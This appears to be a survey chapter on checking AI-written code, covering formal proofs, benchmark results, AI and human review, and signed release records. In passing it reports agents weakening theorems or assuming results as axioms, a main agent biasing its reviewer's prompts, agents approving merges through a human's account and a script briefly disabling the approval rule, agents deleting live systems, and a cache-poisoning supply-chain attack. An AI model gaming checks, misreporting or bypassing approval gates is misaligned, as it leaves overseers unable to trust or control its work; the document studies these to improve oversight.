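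Model checking is useful when the order of events matters. In the shop's refund code, two employees might each try to refund £40 of the same £60 order. For each refund, the software first reads the total refunded so far, then pays if the limit allows. The four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one refund finishes before the other begins, and the shop refuses the second. In the other four, both refunds read a total of zero and the shop pays out £80. A model checker covers all six orders and reports one that overpays, while repeated tests might happen to run only the safe orders. With ten employees, there are about 2.4 × 10^15 orders. Model checkers merge equivalent states to save work, but large systems can still have too many states to check.

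### How a tool proves a loop correct

A precondition states what must be true when a function starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it returns. A loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. This method finds the latest end time in a list. It is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method LatestEnd(ends: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
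  requires |ends| > 0
  ensures m in ends
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |ends| ==> ends[i] <= m
{
  m := ends[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |ends|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |ends|
    invariant m in ends
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> ends[i] <= m
  {
    if ends[n] > m { m := ends[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` lines are the postconditions. The last invariant states that `m` is at least as large as the first `n` end times. Dafny checks the loop as follows:

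1. The invariants hold at the start, when `m` is the first end time and `n` is 1.
2. If they hold before a pass, they hold after it.
3. When the loop stops, `n` equals the length of the list, so the invariants imply the postconditions.

This is a proof by induction, so it covers lists of every length. Dafny also checks that the loop eventually stops. It turns each check into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for values that would make the formula false. If the agent had replaced the `if` line with `m := ends[n]`, the same mistake as in the calendar function, the second check would have failed.

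Verus does much the same for programs in Rust. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts both tools with Lean, where a person or an agent builds the proof from commands called tactics. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof.

### When an empty answer meets the specification

The calendar function merges overlapping intervals, so an obvious requirement is that the output intervals do not overlap. In Dafny, with each interval as a pair of a start (`.0`) and an end (`.1`), that looks like this:

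```dafny
method Merge(input: seq<(real, real)>)
  returns (output: seq<(real, real)>)
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |input| ==> input[i].0 <= input[i].1
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output|
    ==> output[i].1 < output[j].0
{
  output := [];
}
```

This method deletes every meeting, and its proof is valid. An empty list contains no two intervals, so no two of them overlap. The specification also needs to require that the output covers the same points in time as the input:

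```dafny
ghost predicate Covers(s: seq<(real, real)>, x: real) {
  exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && s[i].0 <= x <= s[i].1
}

// added to Merge:
  ensures forall x: real :: Covers(input, x) <==> Covers(output, x)
```

The empty list now fails whenever the input contains a meeting. But there is still a gap. An interval that runs backwards, from 9 to 7, covers no points at all. For the input [1,4], the method could return [1,4] and [9,7] and meet both conditions. A third condition closes the gap:

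```dafny
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |output| ==> output[i].0 <= output[i].1
```

Together, the three conditions allow exactly one correct output for each input. The first condition requires a gap between any two output intervals, so each interval must be one unbroken stretch of busy time. The specification also requires merging a meeting that ends at 2 with one that starts at 2, a choice the calendar's owner may not have considered. It sets no limit on how long the method may take.

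Published specifications have similar gaps. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) shows one in the specification of a Dafny method that finds a number in a sorted list. The original postconditions apply only when the method returns a valid position or −1 for "not found", so a method that always returned −7 would satisfy them.

### How well AI now writes verified code

Some benchmarks require only a proof, while others also require the code or even the specification, so scores are comparable only when the tasks match. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on writing both code and proof. In the main results, from September 2025, the nine models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, while the best single model for each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. In a sample of the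 successes that the team inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language.

Later work has concentrated on smaller sets of tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) selected 423 of the Lean tasks for updated tests and excluded the rest because of problems with their specifications. Provers now solve nearly all of the tasks in VERINA and CLEVER, two of the sources for the vericoding benchmark, at least when given the specification and code.

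The newest results come from three systems. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs an open-weight model. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, which uses Claude Fable 5, and AEGIS, a harder test set. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCo-Prover, which is designed to spend less on the easy parts of a proof.

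| Benchmark | What the AI writes | Result in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VERINA, 189 Lean tasks | Proof | Eureka proved 188 and refuted 1 (November) |
| CLEVER, 161 Lean tasks | Proof | CoCo-Prover proved all 161 (October) |
| CLEVER, the same tasks | Specification, code and proof | The best agent completed 59 (May) |
| AlgoVeri, 77 Lean tasks | Code and proof | Eureka completed all 77 (November) |
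| AEGIS, 2,000 Lean statements about Rust programs | Proof | EasyProver proved 1,054 (October) |
| Vero, 43 Lean repositories | Code and proof | GPT-5.5 completed 27 (August) |

The best model in VERINA's original 2025 evaluation proved 4.9% of the tasks on the first attempt. Eureka costs an average of about six cents per VERINA task at public prices, including failed attempts, and the median solved task takes 19 minutes. Yao and colleagues report proofs of all 189 tasks, including one that Eureka refuted because it lacked a precondition. A sound checker can't accept both a proof and a refutation of the same statement, so the teams probably used different versions of that task.

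Even a short function can need a long proof. In one CLEVER task, the function is a single line of code that joins the numbers from 0 to n with spaces. Its specification splits the text at the spaces and checks that the result is the same numbers. Lean had no ready-made theorem for this, so CoCo-Prover wrote a proof of 191 lines, which took 47 minutes and cost $2.36.

Rust programs are harder to verify because a proof must also rule out faults such as integer overflow. EasyProver resolved every VERINA task but proved only 52.7% of the AEGIS statements within 30 minutes each, though some of the remaining statements may be false. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that on another Rust benchmark, published in May, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but produced a Verus proof for only 14%.

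Whole repositories are even harder. In *Vero*, by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 repositories within 90 minutes. Across all the agents tested, the specifications that failed most often (47.1%) were those that require the output to account for every relevant input. The calendar's coverage condition is one such specification. In five cases, an agent made its proof easier by replacing an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one, which the specifications allowed.

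### Half of the reference specifications

CLEVER gives the AI an English description of a function. The AI writes a formal specification and must prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It then writes the code and proves that it meets the hidden specification. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed every step for one of the 161 tasks.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three coding agents on all 161 CLEVER tasks and examined the failures. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 tasks, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Another 13 tasks had descriptions with more than one defensible reading, so an agent could fail by choosing a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. On the tasks with sound references and descriptions, the best agent completed up to 96.2%.

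An AI can prove code correct against a wrong specification, so a perfect proof score on CLEVER doesn't mean that every program matches its description. Comparing two specifications can also succeed when both are useless, because specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent.

### A compression library in Lean

In 2026, ten agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved properties of the new version, lean-zip. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GB, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original (De Moura, 2026, in *Lean*). De Moura, Lean's chief architect, also reports that the program passed the test suite.

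The tests matter because this theorem has the same weakness as a round-trip test. Two functions that only copied their input would satisfy it.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know about the proofs, and had the agent attack the code for a night. In about 106 million runs on generated inputs, the agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs:

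- The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems at all. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program, could reserve too little memory. It added 24 bytes to the requested size, and for a request of 2^64 − 1 bytes the sum wrapped around to 23.

People and agents can also divide the work. For *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), the authors wrote the core of a program that learns simple state machines by asking questions about them. Claude Code then added the theorems that the whole program gives a correct and minimal answer. The authors reviewed every change, but because Lean checked the proofs, they only had to judge whether the theorems stated the right properties.

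*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct's account of verifying its own protocol, VEIL, gives a rough idea of the effort involved. The verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the protocol, and it exposed a real bug. A mistake in definitions that the proof assumed were correct also weakened one theorem.

### What a proof still takes on trust

The trusted base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running program.

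| Trusted part | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The checker | A bug in Lean's kernel, or in Dafny or its solver, accepts a false proof |
| The axioms | The agent assumes the statement it was supposed to prove |
| The translation | The Lean version of a Rust program behaves differently from the original |
| The compiler and runtime | The compiled program does something the proved code does not, as with the memory fault in Lean's runtime |
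| The hardware | A faulty chip changes a stored value |
| The model of the environment | The payment provider rounds amounts differently from the way the proof assumes |

Both the axioms and the theorem statement need checking. Yao and colleagues found that coding agents facing a hard proof sometimes assumed the result as an axiom or weakened the theorem. Eureka therefore uses a separate program that confirms the theorem is unchanged, rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, and rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel.

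That check would also have stopped a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was enormous, the function's logical definition gave nothing, but its compiled version returned the whole text. The proof used a command that runs compiled code and adds the result as an extra axiom, which appears in Lean's list of what the proof depends on. Combined with the logical definition, this axiom produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers have since fixed the mismatch.

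A team can change what it has to trust, but it always has to trust something. SampCert, a library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, and Amazon Web Services uses it. According to Lean (2026), the deployed version bypasses Lean's compiler, so its users have to trust a custom code-extraction tool instead of the compiler.

The environment can also break a precondition. `Merge` requires every meeting to start no later than it ends. When British clocks go back in autumn, a 20-minute meeting can start at 1:50 and end at 1:10 in local time. If the calendar passes those times to `Merge`, the proof no longer guarantees anything about the result.

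### Will verified software become ordinary?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream by greatly reducing the labour of writing proofs, which has been the main obstacle so far. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann argues that an AI's invented proof steps do no harm because the checker rejects them, and that people could eventually stop reading AI-written code. He accepts that the difficulty will move to writing the specification, but thinks this is far easier than writing a proof by hand.

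Matsakis is also enthusiastic about these tools but doubts that proofs are enough. One example from his work at Amazon is a rule for counting which groups of servers depend on which software libraries. The idea is simple, but the formula is tedious enough that he expects programmers to leave it to an agent. Other requirements, such as his example of a warning that must be "prominent", have no formula. Proofs also take time, and he expects developers to skip them when a mistake would do less harm than the delay.

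The 2026 results support Kleppmann on how much work proofs take, at least for short functions. They also support the concern about specifications, since people carefully building a benchmark got about half of its specifications wrong. Agents may be better at writing specifications too. In the CLEVER audit, they produced specifications that seemed valid for 87% to 99% of the tasks, depending on the agent, though the agents themselves made most of those judgements. But when a description has two reasonable readings, no proof can determine which one the customer meant. For example, someone who uses the calendar still has to decide whether back-to-back meetings should appear as one.

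## Can reviewers, AI or human, find what the tests miss?

AI reviewers find some of the faults that tests miss, but in a November 2026 benchmark the best one found only about a third of the known defects. Human reviewers catch problems that no test checks for. Maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, some because the code was poor and others because it did not fix the bug. Yet most pull requests from agents in one large sample had no recorded human review, and at one startup the only valid approval for 27% of merges came from an agent.

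### Setting up a reviewing model

A reviewing model is usually an ordinary language model with different instructions and fewer permissions than the one that wrote the code. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, for example, the main agent starts a reviewer in a new session and gives it the path of the file to review. The reviewer can read files but not change them, so it can't fix a problem without leaving a record. It compares the work with a fixed list of defects, such as an acceptance criterion that depends on someone's opinion or a check that can't run as written. It labels each finding as blocking, serious or an observation, and the main agent must fix the blocking ones.

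The reviewer was instructed that "no defect found" was a legitimate answer and should be the usual one. It gave that answer in only 5 of 111 reviews. The other reviews, mostly of specifications, plans and task lists, produced 508 findings, 75 of them blocking. Nobody established how many of the findings were real, so the work may have been poor, or the reviewer may have reported defects that weren't there.

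The separation between author and reviewer also failed in practice. The main agent was supposed to send the reviewer only the file's path and the stage of work, but 39 of the 81 recorded prompts contained extra text, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier findings. A reviewer that receives such a claim is no longer judging the file alone. A harness could prevent this by writing the prompt itself.

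### Does a fresh session help?

A model that reviews its work in the session that produced it still has the whole conversation as input, including its reasons for each choice, which may bias it towards approval. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them under several conditions. For a later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models from OpenAI and Google reviewed the same material.

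| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with only the work | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
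| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only the work | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

F1 combines the two percentages into one score, which is high only if both are. The fresh session scored significantly higher than a second review in the same session (adjusted p = 0.004), but its advantage over a single same-session review was not significant (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's paper reported an advantage over a single review. Song later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's own output. With that run included, the advantage would have been significant (p = 0.043). A fresh session still takes little effort to start, and these results are a good reason not to ask the same session for a second review.

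In every row, about two-thirds or more of the findings matched no planted error. Some may be real defects that predate the planted errors, but Song did not check.

### When two reviewers accept the same wrong code

Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of wrong patches, and a team merges a patch only if both accept it. If their mistakes are independent, both accept a wrong patch 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, or 4%. Gao and colleagues give a formula that also covers reviewers with shared blind spots:

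P(both accept, given that the code is wrong) = f₁f₂ + D

Here f₁ and f₂ are the reviewers' false acceptance rates, as shares of the wrong code. D is the dependence between them: how much more often they accept the same wrong code than independent reviewers would. If D is 0.1, the result is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.14

so 14% of wrong patches get through instead of 4%. If both reviewers accepted exactly the same wrong patches, D would be 0.16 and the pair would let through 20%, the same as one reviewer alone. Like any extra gate, the second reviewer also refuses some correct work that the first would pass.

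A reviewer in a new session does not share the coding agent's conversation, but if it runs on the same model, it still shares all the training. Two models from different companies also learn from much of the same public code and text, so both may accept a common mistake as correct. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors.

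Gao and colleagues measured D for three small models that judged revised programs, setting each model's threshold so that it accepted 70% of the programs. For two Qwen models, D was 0.060 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.133), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between their false acceptances. The D of 0.1 in the example above corresponds to a similar correlation, about 0.63 (0.1 / 0.16), so dependence that strong is realistic.

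The larger Qwen model and DeepSeek-Coder, which is from another company, had a correlation of only 0.02, though with a wide interval. But a different model must also be competent to be useful as a second reviewer, and DeepSeek-Coder was much worse at judging programs. Of the programs it accepted, 24.0% were wrong, compared with 4.1% for the larger Qwen model.

Song's results also support this. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, each in a fresh session, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were statistically independent, both would have missed about 36% of the errors (94/150 × 86/150).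 Both actually missed 43%, so D is about 0.07 for missed errors.

These results come from one run, and the mixed pair did less well in others. All the material was in Korean, and an automatic matcher decided which findings were right. On the ten pieces of code, Claude's F1 was 40.7% and GPT-5.4's was 29.8%, though Song did not test that difference.

### How many real defects do AI reviewers find?

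Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the bugs that get into real projects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 584 defects from SWE-bench to the pull requests that introduced them. AI reviewers examined each pull request with access to the whole repository. The best reviewers identified about 33% of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, identified 8.1%. The projects had merged these pull requests, so their human reviewers presumably missed the defects. A sample of bugs that reviewers usually catch would probably give higher figures.

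Longer reviews don't seem to solve the problem. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews with several rounds of discussion and revision and found that existing review tools consistently missed most defects or found them unevenly across programming languages. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench, who could run the finished code, were right only 53% of the time.

The company accounts are more positive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a system that runs on nearly every pull request at the company. Several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found problems in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of changes with fewer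 than 50.

In one case, a one-line change that looked routine would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have caught it alone.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That suggests far fewer false alarms than in Song's experiment, but engineers may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it. Anthropic sells the product and gives no figure for the bugs that the system missed. Its account is good evidence that AI review finds real bugs in daily work, but not that a change is safe when the review finds nothing.

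By October, the Claude Code team was trying to minimise human review time without causing more incidents or reverts (changes that undo an earlier merge), according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that one reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The team now asks for human approval depending on how risky a change is (InfoQ, 2026). In March, Anthropic had said that approval was "still a human call". In November, it released Claude Ship, which can approve pull requests under rules that a team sets (TechRepublic, *Anthropic Claude Ship*, 2026).

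### Agents that check less in a team

A team of agents can check its work less thoroughly than one agent working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

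The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. The other 73 would cost $500 each, bringing the average to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents favoured.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will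 do on another.

Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task, but explained the gap much less clearly on the news task.

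The team tried several remedies. The table gives their average effect on the sepsis task, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Change in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
| --- | --- |
| Group chat | +12.5 points (not significant) |
| A document stating the safety requirements of the whole system | +15.2 points |
| One programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system | +26.4 points |
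| Both the document and the safety lead | +31.8 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 points |

Reviewing each part before accepting it did not reliably help, regardless of who did the review. Even telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. The safety lead, by contrast, was responsible for making the complete program safe and was allowed to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks with a built-in conflict, so these effects may differ in size for ordinary bugs. A team of agents still seems to need one member who is required to run the finished program, because all eight parts can be approved without anyone having run them together.

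### What maintainers reject

Human reviewers also judge things that tests can't measure. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers (people who decide what enters a project) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

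They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. Across all tasks, including those where the patch failed the tests, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

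The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- The code was too long, ignored the project's conventions or had other quality problems.
- The patch broke other code.
- The patch did not fix the reported problem, or its solution had bugs.

GPT-5's patches had notably more quality problems than the Claude models' patches. Stronger tests could catch many of the patches that broke something or missed the bug. In the study by Yu and colleagues, about a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests failed stronger ones. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from faults that tests don't measure, although the two studies used different patches.

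The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers also had no CI results, though they knew the patches had passed automated tests. They ignored missing tests at the researchers' request, which favoured the agents.

The agents are also old, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over that period, benchmark scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the difference was only weakly significant and depended on which models the researchers included. The share of a late-2026 agent's passing patches that maintainers would refuse is unknown.

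### Who reads agents' pull requests?

The maintainers in that experiment were paid to read every patch. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects without such an arrangement. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and a person took part in reviewing 16%.

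This doesn't mean that people neglect agents' code more than human-written code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans were involved in both kinds about equally often.

| | Pull requests by agents | Pull requests by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number examined | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
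| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI tool | 25.9% | 1.6% |

About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands, such as asking a tool to fix an error, rather than judgements of the code. Duma and colleagues also counted short comments such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as direct review. But people may have read and approved some pull requests without commenting, so the true share with human review is probably higher than 16%.

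Reviews are probably thin partly because there is so much code to review. At Anthropic, code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, and review became a bottleneck. The company's customers described the same problem and said many pull requests got "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic also reports that its merges per day have grown more than tenfold.

Public projects show signs of a similar strain. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AI-written changes received 1.44 review comments per thousand lines in June 2026 and other changes received 1.82, or 36% and 46% of the rate for non-AI changes in early 2024. Fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved or become more repetitive, so the drop doesn't prove that reviewers are overloaded.

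AI-written code can also take more work when a person does review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some open-source projects have responded with rules that allow AI assistance only if contributors disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

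### An approval that nobody may have given

A record of human approval doesn't prove that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit analysis software. Manji, its technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and most of them acted through Manji's own GitHub account.

From 3 October 2026, a change could enter the main version only with a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. By 16 October, the company had merged 263 changes under this rule, not counting automatic updates of outside libraries, and all of them met both conditions. But in 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval, through the lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried marks of an agent's work, although GitHub showed one person as its author and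 another as its approver.

Manji had made some of these decisions and asked a session to pass them on, but had left others to the sessions. Nobody recorded which were which, so the number of merges without a human decision could be anywhere from 0 to 71, and nobody can now find out. The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but one of the two engineers reported that review agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post.

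The shared account also let agents change the approval rule. On 29 September, before the stricter period began, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later.

Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from named people, and letting only people change the gate's settings. An agent could then comment on a change but could not give the approval the gate requires. The company had not done this when the paper appeared.

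Both engineers also told Manji that their reviews had made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One ran an agent's test five times and saw it fail three times, although CI had passed it. Reading the diff alone, or approving an unchanged diff again, had added little.

### Matching the reviewer to the fault

AI reviewers seem best at finding faults that are visible in the material they receive. Missing work is hard to spot because there is no faulty line to point to. In Song's experiment, Claude in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors and 37% of contradictions, but only 19% of cases where something necessary was missing. GPT-5.4, which also had the original request, found 58%, 53% and 21%, respectively.

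None of these studies had people and AI reviewers examine the same changes, so the division in this table is a judgement based on separate results.

| Fault | Most suitable reviewer |
| --- | --- |
| A wrong value, a contradiction or a bug in nearby code | An AI reviewer on every change, ideally with a second capable model |
| A report that claims more than the agent's log supports | An AI reviewer with access to the log |
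| Parts that work separately but fail together | One person or agent who is responsible for the whole program and runs it |
| Code that ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to maintain | A maintainer of the project |
| A missing or unwanted feature | Someone who knows what the users need, with the acceptance criteria at hand |
| A plausible result that is wrong in practice | Someone who can test the program on real data |

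Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends a similar division, with AI reviewing every change and engineers judging its intent and risk. This uses limited human time sensibly, but faulty code can get through if engineers never check whether it works. Some patches had a reasonable aim and passed the tests, but the maintainers rejected them because they did not fix the bug. For a change that could do serious harm, the human reviewer should also run the program on a case the agent did not choose.

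## What evidence do release and production use add?

Release adds evidence that the program users receive came from the source code the team reviewed, and production use adds evidence of how often that program fails under real conditions. But a faulty program can still have a signed build record, and 3,000 successful requests in a row rule out only failure rates of about 0.1% or more. Neither kind of evidence would have prevented several incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents reportedly deleted live systems, because the agents acted on those systems directly instead of releasing new code.

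### Tying the released program to the reviewed source

Customers of an online shop use a package that a build system made from the code in the shop's repository. The build system might use the wrong commit, or someone might swap the finished package for another. A build record, or provenance, guards against both by listing the package's hash, the commit it came from, the build system and the settings.

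Other people can rely on the record only if they know who made it, so the build system signs it. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids the need for a permanent key that someone could steal. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

1. The build system creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public, and presents a token that identifies the workflow it is running.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to that workflow.
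3. The build system signs with the private key and then discards it.
4. A public, append-only log stores the hash, the signature and the certificate.

Signed statements can cover other stages too. in-toto, an open-source framework, gives them a common format called an attestation, which identifies its subject by hash. SLSA (2023) published an example by in-toto's maintainers that connects several of them:

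| Attestation | Subject | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout | Commit abcdef123456 | The command that fetched the source |
| Review | The same commit | A review with the result "passed" |
| Tests | The same commit | Passing tests on Linux and Windows, with a hash of the test configuration |
| Build | Package ff332109abdd | The build service and the commit it used |

The project's owners also sign a policy that states who may carry out each step. A program can then start from a downloaded package, find the commit in the build record, and check for a review and a passing test run of that commit. However, a valid review record does not show that the review was sound. At the startup Manji studied, an agent that approved a change through the technical lead's account could have produced a valid review record.

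SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades builds by how hard their records are to forge. SLSA's *Build* sets three levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A build record exists | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
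| 3 | Builds cannot influence one another, and their steps cannot reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

A build record only offers protection if someone checks it. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* recommends checking the signature and the package's hash, then comparing the build system, source repository and settings with the expected values. These checks don't test whether the program works, and SLSA lists code quality as something it doesn't cover. If the refund code pays back £80 on a £60 order, a level 3 record still correctly shows that the faulty program came from the reviewed source.

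### Malicious packages with valid signatures

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, an open-source collection of JavaScript libraries. The files carried valid attestations. SLSA (2026) explains how the attackers did it:

1. They opened a pull request, and a misconfigured workflow ran its code with the trusted repository's permissions.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
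3. The real release workflow loaded those files, which read the signing token from the machine's memory and published the packages.

The attackers' code ran inside the genuine release workflow, so the attestations named the right repository, workflow and build service, and a check of those details would have passed.

SLSA argues that a level 3 build service would have stopped this attack by preventing one build from poisoning another's cache. The attestations built into npm, the registry that distributes the packages, reach only level 2. SLSA is defending its own standard, but it also concedes that no attestation policy helps once hostile code runs inside a trusted build.

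Both workflow runs that published the packages failed. A test step caught a problem, but the packages were already public. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. An independent party could also rebuild a package from the same source and compare the result with the published one, though this requires a build that gives identical output every time.

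### Checking approval again at release

A genuine approval can stop being valid even if the code and the policy stay the same. The final check in Koch's design therefore also covers whether the approver still has authority, whether someone has already used the approval, and whether it applies to this action on this system. Koch also separates permission from outcome, because an approved release can fail halfway, and after a timeout it may be unclear whether the release happened.

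*Loop Engineering* describes a system of this kind at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Separate agents plan, build, review and release changes to a test environment. Each approval must come from a trusted person and can be used only once, for one action on one exact commit in one environment. After a release, the agent must confirm that the intended version is running and healthy. The company added this rule because a deployment service had once accepted a request before the running program changed.

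One change shows how strict the system is. The system refused a reply to the agent's plan because it contained other text besides the approval phrase, and an exact reply came two hours later. The change eventually reached the test environment, where the right version ran without restarts and passed two end-to-end checks. Forty-three minutes later, a review led to a new commit, and the system cancelled the earlier approval and test evidence. When the reviewing agent looked at the replacement about an hour later, the CI results were still for an earlier state of the code, so the agent stopped instead of reusing them.

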